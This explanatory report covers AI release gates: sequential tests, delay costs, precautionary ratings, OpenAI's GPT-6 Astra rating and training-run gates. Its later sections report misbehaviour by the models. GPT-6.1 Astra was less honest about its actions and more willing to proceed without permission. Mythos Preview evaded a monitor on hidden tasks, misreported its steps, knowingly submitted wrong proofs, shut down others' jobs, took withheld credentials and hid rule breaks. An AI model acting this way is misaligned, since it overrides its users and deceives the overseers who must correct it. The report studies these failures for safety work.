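Developers often check results as they arrive or rerun a test after a bad result. If they stop as soon as a result looks good, a dangerous system gets several chances to pass.

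In the worked example, a dangerous checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing the fast test. Suppose the team reruns the test with new questions after each flag and releases the checkpoint after its first pass. If the results are independent, a dangerous checkpoint has a 27% chance of passing within three attempts and a 52% chance within seven. Safe checkpoints also pass more often, but that doesn't make up for the extra false passes. The cost per checkpoint rises from 1.95 to 2.75 with three attempts and to 5.22 with seven, which is more than the cost of holding every checkpoint.

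*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a system that should be held has at least a 5% chance of passing each check, whatever happened before, it has at least a 39% chance of passing at least one of the first ten. With enough checks, it is almost certain to pass one.

The team in the example could avoid the error by counting every result instead of only the latest. Two flags followed by a pass have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125, or about 2.5. The probability of danger is then 12%, so the checkpoint should stay on hold.

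*Knowing When to Stop* makes a similar argument for Bayesian methods, which update a starting probability with each result. The final probability depends on the starting one and on all the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. This suits the cost rule, which needs a probability of danger. But the probability is only as reliable as the starting assumptions, and the base rate of dangerous checkpoints is usually uncertain. The method can also go wrong if the model changes during the test, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did while METR was evaluating it.

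### Tests that a developer can stop at any time

Sequential tests limit the total error across all checks. The simplest approach is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the permitted error between them. For a total error of 5% over ten checks, each check could have an error of 0.5%. This is often stricter than necessary, and it leaves no permitted error for an eleventh check.

An *always-valid* test keeps its error limit however often the developer looks. The usual explanation is a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.01 after each response without a failure and by 0.01 after each failure. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

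0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

so the gambler makes no profit on average. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. A result called Ville's inequality shows that in either case the gambler has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 units. The developer can therefore check after every response and stop when the total reaches 20. For an error limit of α, the target is 1/α. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same target for evaluating language models, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses related methods for audits in which the tester chooses new cases as results come in.

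If the model never fails, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after 302 responses, while a fixed-length test needs 299. After a failure, the gambler needs about 463 clean responses to recover the loss. Halving the bets cuts this to about 137, but a model with no failures then needs 601 responses to pass.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses kinds of failure that testers haven't seen yet, since developers can often fix the kinds they know about. The developer chooses a limit ε for the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure, and a limit α for the risk of stopping too early. Testing ends when an always-valid upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure falls below ε. The method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

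Li and colleagues tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. With ε at 10% and perfect labels, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average. They then had an automated judge label most of the sessions and checked a sample against the correct labels. This cut the number of correct labels needed to 896, which saves reviewers' time, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943, which can delay the release.

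Even after this testing, up to one session in ten could contain a new kind of failure. The method also requires test sessions that resemble later use or differ from it in a known way. If the true chance of a new failure is just below the limit, testing can take a very long time.

### Two release gates tested on small systems

Cho and Sun used an always-valid statistical test to decide when a coding model should submit its work. For each task, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote ten programs in succession. After each one, they applied the statistical test to the results of 30 software tests and either released the program or waited for the next. Another 70 hidden software tests determined whether the program was correct.

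The gate compared each score with those of 170 earlier programs that had scored well but were wrong. Twenty-four of these had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a perfect score was only moderate evidence that a program was correct. The gate added up the evidence over successive programs and released one when the total reached 1/α. Cho and Sun compared the gate with three simpler rules. One released a program when the model seemed confident, another when the scores were high and stable, and the third when a single score passed the limit.

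| Rule | Released on 30 tasks the model never solved | Released on 148 tasks it solved at least once | Average attempt at release on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| Stable score | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.5 |
| Single score, 20% limit | 6.7% | 99.3% | 1.4 |
| Single score, 10% limit | 0% | 0% | None released |
| Accumulated evidence, 20% limit | 3.3% | 80.4% | 4.3 |
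| Accumulated evidence, 10% limit | 0% | 77.0% | 6.3 |

At the 10% limit, the gate made no false releases, but it withheld all ten programs for 23% of the solvable tasks and took about three times as many attempts as the confidence rule. The evidence of safety is limited, because zero false releases in 30 tasks still leaves an upper bound of about 10% on the false-release rate. At the 20% limit, the single-score rule made two false releases and the new gate made one, which is too small a difference to show which is safer. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the earlier failures scored at least as well as new ones tend to, and that could stop being true if the model changes.

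*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) studies a release gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points below the old version's. In its stricter setting, it sends the new version to a person if that probability is at least 40% and blocks it if the probability is 80% or more. The paper compares this gate with a simple one that releases a version unless its measured pass rate is more than 3 points lower, using simulated data in which the new version is 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better.

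| Test cases | Worse version released, simple gate | Worse version released, AGO | Unchanged version held, simple gate | Unchanged version held, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% |

AGO released fewer of the worse versions than the simple gate at every sample size, but it also held more versions that had not changed. Under the cost rule, if 5% of new versions are worse and the rest are unchanged, AGO with 200 test cases is better than the simple gate when a false pass is at least 16 times as bad as a false hold. Many of AGO's holds only send a version to a consultant for review, so they may do little harm. But even with 200 cases, AGO released more than a fifth of the worse versions.

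Zeloni and colleagues also tested the AI judges that such a gate relies on. In a pilot with 300 cases, a cheap judge had to recognise answers that the source documents didn't support. When it scored one supported and one unsupported answer, it gave the supported one the higher score 56.3% of the time, with a plausible range from 49.5% to 63.1%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the pilot couldn't show that the judge was better than chance. With 1,200 cases, the figure was 60.3% and the range no longer included 50%, but the judge was still poor. Its output was always correctly formatted and its explanations were plausible, so users could easily have trusted it.

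Both studies concern small systems, where a mistake means a faulty program or a wrong answer about a document. They show that these methods can reduce false passes, though with more holds or longer waits. We can't tell from these results how well the methods would work for a frontier model, which has far fewer comparable past cases and could do much more harm.

### What a delay costs

The cost of waiting, C, is hard to estimate because a delay affects some people more than others. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team may have no alternative. Withholding could then delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

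In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the benefit that a release would add for that group. In the main example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after a year without a release, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help defenders more.

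Commey warns that this doesn't make release the better choice. Less capable attackers may have no substitute, so a release gives them the full benefit. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than attackers do. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders after one year.

The argument is also much stronger for long restrictions than for short holds. At the rates in Commey's main example, only 3.6% of attackers and 2.6% of defenders would find a substitute during a two-week evaluation. Commey also cites UK AI Security Institute findings that, in July 2026, the best models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who relied on published weights would therefore usually have to wait longer than a typical evaluation takes.

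Even a short restriction can do harm in an emergency. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders' work or how long they delay it.

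Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31.3%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities. With narrower ranges, keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of cases, and with wider ones in 32.3%. Commey's comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for setting C.

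The developer's losses can also differ from society's. Commey notes that a company may bear only part of the harm from a release, which encourages it to release too much. In the worked example, a company that bore a tenth of the harm would use an L of 20 and release every checkpoint. Its own loss would be 1.00 per checkpoint, while the total loss to society would be 10. A company may also release too little, because it can profit from keeping a model exclusive while defenders outside the company bear the harm.

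### When a loss has no agreed price

The strongest objection to the cost rule concerns catastrophes. Nobody can put a credible value on the harm from an engineered pandemic, and the holding limit depends on that value. If L is a million times C, the limit is one in a million. If L is infinite, the developer must hold any system with any chance of being dangerous. The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions, which is a weak justification when a single mistake can't be undone. Commey's model doesn't solve this, because the user has to supply the value of a catastrophe.

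A developer can instead fix the largest risk it will accept. Li and colleagues' ε and α and Cho and Sun's α are limits of this kind, and none requires the developer to put a number on the harm. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still agree on a limit, and the developer can publish it before seeing the results. If the decision relies on an older test result, the limit also needs a safety margin for growth in the model's abilities since then.

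A fixed limit still implies a trade-off between harm and delay. Holding any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous means treating a false pass as 99 times as bad as a false hold. With a limit of 0.1%, the ratio is 999. A developer that refuses to choose a ratio can still calculate the one its limit implies and check whether it would defend that ratio.

The developer also has to specify which risk the limit covers. Cho and Sun limit the share of bad cases that get through, which is equivalent to setting a minimum sensitivity. This avoids estimating the base rate, but the number of bad cases that get through still depends on it. With a 10% limit, a screen of 1,000 checkpoints could pass five dangerous ones at a base rate of 5%, and 20 at a base rate of 20%. A limit for each release can also permit a large total risk. If each of 100 releases has an independent 1% chance of causing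 a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep the total below 1%, each release would need a limit of about 0.01%.

Such strict limits may be impossible to verify with ordinary tests. Kaur considers a test of 100,000 independent prompts that finds no failures. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, that result wouldn't even halve the odds that a model has the given rate rather than half of it. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

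## Restricting a model before the evaluation is finished

When ordinary tests can't show that a model is safe enough, a developer can restrict it first and finish the evaluation afterwards. Under this *precautionary rule*, the developer applies the safeguards for a dangerous capability as soon as the developer can't rule that capability out, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

Suppose a developer treats a capability as ruled out when its probability is below 2%, and as confirmed when it is above 90%. After a week of testing, the developer puts the probability that a new model has the capability at 30%. A developer that waits for confirmation would release the model with its usual safeguards. A developer following the precautionary rule would apply stronger safeguards now and remove them if the full evaluation brings the probability below 2%. If the 30% estimate is accurate,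 seven in ten such restrictions will be false holds, meaning the model lacks the capability. Under the cost rule, a developer accepts that many false holds when a false pass, which leaves a model that has the capability without the stronger safeguards, would do far more harm.

How many models the rule restricts depends heavily on how a developer interprets "rule out". No evaluation can reduce the probability of danger to zero, so a developer would restrict every model under a literal reading and almost none under a loose one. OpenAI leaves the judgement to a committee.

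### How OpenAI classifies a model

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the *High* threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the *Critical* threshold creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

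The procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the framework covers the system. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards for the risks at that threshold.
2. Staff run the *scalable evaluations*, which are automated tests of proxies for each dangerous ability. They use the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
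3. They compare the results with *indicative thresholds*, scores that OpenAI fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical.
4. They put the results into a *Capabilities Report*, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
5. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive.
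6. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

A deep dive checks what the automated tests found through slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

A score above an indicative threshold doesn't automatically restrict a model. The group considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so it could decide that a high score came from a flawed test. If it places the model at High, staff write a separate report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its recommendation.

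As a precaution, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before the formal decision if a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Under a stricter rule for Critical models, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement shows why waiting for full confirmation can be dangerous. A model reaches the threshold if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It also does so if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. A company that relied on the lagging indicator would have been using a Critical model for months before it applied the safeguards.

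### Clearing a model without a deep dive

If a model scores below all its indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. No outside expert has to examine the model, so it can be cleared for release on the fast tests alone. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, no later step is certain to reveal it.

OpenAI aims for automated tests with high precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous models that are flagged. But a company can't measure recall if it orders deep dives only on models with high scores. Suppose OpenAI tests 40 updates, the automated tests flag eight, and deep dives confirm that six of the eight are dangerous. The precision is 75%. If the other 32 are all safe, the recall is 100%, but if five of them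 are dangerous, it is about 55%. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests, but the framework sets no schedule for them and doesn't require them to include models with low scores. It also gives no values for the indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how large a safety margin they contain.

A company's tests can also miss a problem because they don't cover it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff, using a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. These failures concerned the model's behaviour, not a capability threshold, but capability tests can also have incomplete coverage.

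The main argument for clearing low-scoring models is that experts have limited time. Three-week deep dives on all 40 updates would take 120 team-weeks, or more than two teams working all year. Deep dives on only the eight flagged models would take 24 team-weeks. Low scores can also be more informative than high ones. In METR's study of code review, failing the automated tests was a much more reliable sign than passing them. This supports OpenAI's procedure if the tests cover abilities that an attacker would need and the indicative thresholds are low enough. The group can also order deep dives on models with low scores, and choosing a few of these at random would show how often the automated tests miss something.

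OpenAI kept the procedure in its next major policy document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. The document explains how OpenAI's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally.

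In August, OpenAI began a larger revision of the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI announced that month concerned monitoring, alignment and security, especially during training, and did not include a deep dive for every model.

### GPT-6 Astra

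Before August 2026, OpenAI had not rated any model above High in cybersecurity. Early that month, its internal tests of the unreleased Astra showed large gains in programming and hacking. On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

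A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI was still running tests and had not yet shown that Astra met either condition.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

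This was less strict than a literal reading of the framework. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On August 7 OpenAI had not yet rated Astra Critical, and it could argue that its new controls were the required safeguards. But version 2 set no detailed Critical standard, so outsiders had nothing to compare the controls with. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating.

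Some of the pauses had a different cause. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had stopped much of the work in which models could run code or reach the internet from its research systems. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what was still on hold on August 18:

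| Work | Status on August 18, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Astra training and evaluations that met the new controls | Continuing |
| Other Astra work | Many jobs paused until staff moved them to more secure systems |
| Safety and alignment research | First in line for the move |
| Smaller training runs | Continuing, partly to test the safeguards |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold |

OpenAI also used a precautionary rule for individual alerts. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The deadline prevents a slow investigation from leaving a dangerous activity running.

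OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 but still held back some smaller experiments. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, 25 days after announcing that it could not rule this out (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had known about.

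Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This was more direct evidence than a benchmark score because the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws in real, well-protected systems. But the threshold refers to "many" such systems, and the published examples involve only browser software and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge whether they were enough.

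OpenAI concluded that its safeguards now made Astra safe enough to release. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, and to expand defensive use later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered high-risk. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking.

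Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI planned to delay the release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements as a whole, but gave no total. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, though the figure varied widely between tasks. Because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, its published figures don't show how much of the cost came from Astra's provisional rating.

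The final result supports the decision to restrict Astra early. Without the restriction, OpenAI would have kept training and testing a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But OpenAI made both assessments, and it knew the provisional result when it made the final one. An outside team that did not know the provisional result would have been a stronger check.

### Earlier precautionary ratings

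Developers had applied safeguards as a precaution at least three times before Astra, but the later evidence on those ratings is much weaker.

| Model | Precautionary rating | Most relevant later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3, for weapons of mass destruction | A laboratory trial that included the model but could not settle the question |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology and chemistry | The same precautionary rating for GPT-5 |
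| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | High in cybersecurity | A High rating for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Confirmation after more benchmarks and expert tests |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), safeguards that protect the model's weights from theft and limit its help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model needed this level, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk as it had for earlier models. It said it might relax the safeguards if further study showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

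Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial later provided some evidence about Anthropic's decision, because Claude Opus 4 was among the models participants could use. But the results were too uncertain to show whether the decision was right. Participants also used models from several companies, so the trial could not isolate the effect of Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold for this rating, the company had already described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In August it gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, but this did not test whether the ChatGPT agent rating was correct.

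Even a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial might not settle this rating. OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps people with basic technical training compared with the tools available in 2021, whereas Hong and colleagues recruited people with little laboratory experience and compared AI with the internet of 2025. A full evaluation of the rating would have to use the same kind of participants and the same baseline as the threshold.

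The rating for GPT-5.3-Codex followed a rapid rise in scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models scored 27% in August 2025 and 76% in November. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was now assuming new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI could therefore prepare safeguards before it knew which model would need them.

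OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That makes the earlier concern about GPT-5.3-Codex look reasonable, but GPT-5.6 Sol is newer and probably stronger, so its rating doesn't establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High, but wrote that it was "designating" Astra as Critical.

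A developer has little reason to settle a precautionary rating later. Once the safeguards are in place, confirming that the model is dangerous wouldn't change what the developer does, and its specialists have newer models to test. Users may then put up with unnecessary refusals for as long as the model remains available. The developer also doesn't learn how accurate its precautionary ratings are. The evidence confirms one of the four in the table, so the share that were right could be anywhere from a quarter to all. When it announces a rating, a developer could reduce this uncertainty by also publishing a date for the full evaluation and the results that would lead it to lift the restriction.

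### Gates on training runs

A release gate comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addressed this mainly through forecasts and capability ratings. If OpenAI predicted that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it would choose a checkpoint to evaluate. A Critical rating required safeguards during development. A training run that nobody expected to be dangerous could continue without that evaluation or those safeguards.

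On September 20, 2026, an incident during a training run led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader requirement, under which a developer would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In a safety case for a training run, a developer might argue that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors would detect an attempt and that staff could stop the run in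 time. The developer would support each claim with test results.

The proposal would require documentation for every frontier run, so this gate doesn't depend on a fast capability test. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a low score could spare a model the stronger safeguards. The proposal's weakness is that OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, so a run could continue with documents that don't meet that standard. OpenAI also expects its safety cases to be less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability can bring complex new behaviour. It was still writing the framework that would set out these practices. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a large improvement.

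In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission. This was an ordinary hold, not a precautionary one, because the tests were complete. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A release gate and a training gate need separate rules because cancelling the release kept the model from users but didn't determine whether that further training would be safe.

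On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out requirements for research, internal use and public release, including a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments, and IT之家 reports that training systems have no live internet access. Before and during internal use, OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and monitoring, because staff may give the model access to code and internal systems.

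OpenAI also built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This reduces the harm from a mistaken decision to continue, since staff can end the run soon after they see a problem. It can't prevent harm that happens before anyone notices, so it can't replace the review before the run.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will run two outside assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says these complement its safety cases. thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that the assessors don't get the same access as employees, which chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

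Competition may be the hardest obstacle to gates on training. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of models it could not adequately control. Axios quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. OpenAI did pause, but it is similarly concerned about making safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow. It therefore wants shared capability thresholds that no developer may pass until it has shown its safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes that developers show they can still monitor their models.

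## Releasing a model before the evaluation is finished

A developer that thinks a model is probably safe can release it while the slow tests continue. This *provisional release* makes sense only if the developer can notice a mistake and withdraw the model before it does much harm.

### What makes a release provisional

A provisional release limits who can use the model or what they can do with it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to its staff and then to a small group of partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic released its next leading model as Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 adds classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On hacking tasks, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as a model that people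 could already use.

The developer also has to decide before release what would make it withdraw the model, and monitor the model once it is released. For example, it might withdraw a coding model after one confirmed attempt to steal a password, or if reviewers confirm serious problems in twice as many sessions as with the previous model. These conditions are harder to agree on after release, when customers depend on the model and staff have reasons to explain away a bad result.

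Finally, the developer needs a date for the full evaluation result. Without one, a provisional release can become permanent because nobody reviews it. Under a stricter version, permission for the release expires on that date, so if the evaluation is late, the developer has to close access or make a new decision. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, argues for a similar combination of staged deployment, live monitoring and authorisation that the developer has to renew.

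### How much harm happens before withdrawal

Let N be the number of users, q the number of requests each sends per day, and f the share of requests that end in a harmful failure. If the developer takes t_d days to detect the problem and t_r days to withdraw the model, the expected number of failures is

N × q × f × (t_d + t_r)

If 10,000 users each send 20 requests a day and one request in 100,000 fails, two failures occur per day. If detecting the problem takes three days and withdrawing the model takes one more, there are eight failures in total. With 100 million users, there are 80,000.

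Detection time also depends on the number of users, because a busy service produces failures sooner. If monitoring catches a share s of failures, the first alert comes after an average of 1/s failures, however many people use the model. If the developer starts the withdrawal at the first alert, the expected total is

1/s + N × q × f × t_r

The table assumes that monitoring catches half the failures and that withdrawal takes one day.

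| Users | Failures per day | Average wait for the first alert | Failures before withdrawal is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 100 days | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 day | 4 |
| 1 million | 200 | 14 minutes | 202 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 9 seconds | 20,002 |

Limiting the number of users mostly prevents failures during the withdrawal. A faster withdrawal has the same effect. With 100 million users, cutting the withdrawal to one hour would reduce the total number of failures to about 835. Neither measure prevents the two failures that occur on average before the first alert. Better monitoring could reduce that number to one, which is still too many if a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

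A very small release also reveals little about rare failures. With 100 users, the developer would wait more than three months on average for an alert, so a first week without one would be almost no evidence of safety.

These figures assume that the monitoring works and that someone acts on the first alert. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted much longer. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Over those 11 months, 133 million chats went unfiltered, an average of about 400,000 a day. Most of them probably had nothing to do with weapons, so the total doesn't measure the harm. But the case shows that a developer can wrongly believe for almost a year that a safeguard is working.

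### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then run early snapshots in tools such as Claude Code, where a model edits files and runs commands with limited supervision. Because of the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities, Anthropic kept the model's first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group.

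During the window, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. According to Anthropic, these included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI system puts the model through many invented situations
- a second version of the audit that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test
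- checks for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities
- a replay of one week of real requests from staff to coding agents
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they opened the internal tools to the model.

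The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and recommended going ahead with the release. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Its skill made these problems harder to spot, though reviewers could still find them.

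Anthropic began using the model internally on February 24, 2026. Over the following weeks, it recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job, and it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted work it had done for a staff member on a public website, against that person's wishes. Several times it obtained passwords or other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it broke a rule and then tried to hide what it had done.

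Anthropic acknowledges that the window did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during later monitored use. It gives three reasons:

- The automated auditor has trouble faking very long work sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes a large number of sessions.
- Restricting access to a small group also restricts the variety of tasks that the model meets.
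- A 24-hour deadline led the team to concentrate on the most obvious failures.

The problems were hard to find because they were so rare. The team would have needed about 300,000 test interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. Running the same tests for more days might not have helped much, because the auditor could not imitate the long sessions in which the problems occurred.

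On tests of a model's inclinations, another fast signal, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview posed a greater risk, which Anthropic attributes to its abilities and the new tasks people gave it. A model that misbehaves half as often can still do more harm if each mistake is more than twice as damaging, and a gate that measures only the frequency of misbehavior would not detect this.

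Anthropic still considers the window worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot so that technical problems don't use up the 24 hours. It also wants to run more of the tests inside the tools that staff use. These changes address the first and third reasons better than the second, because a small group will still give the model a narrow range of work.

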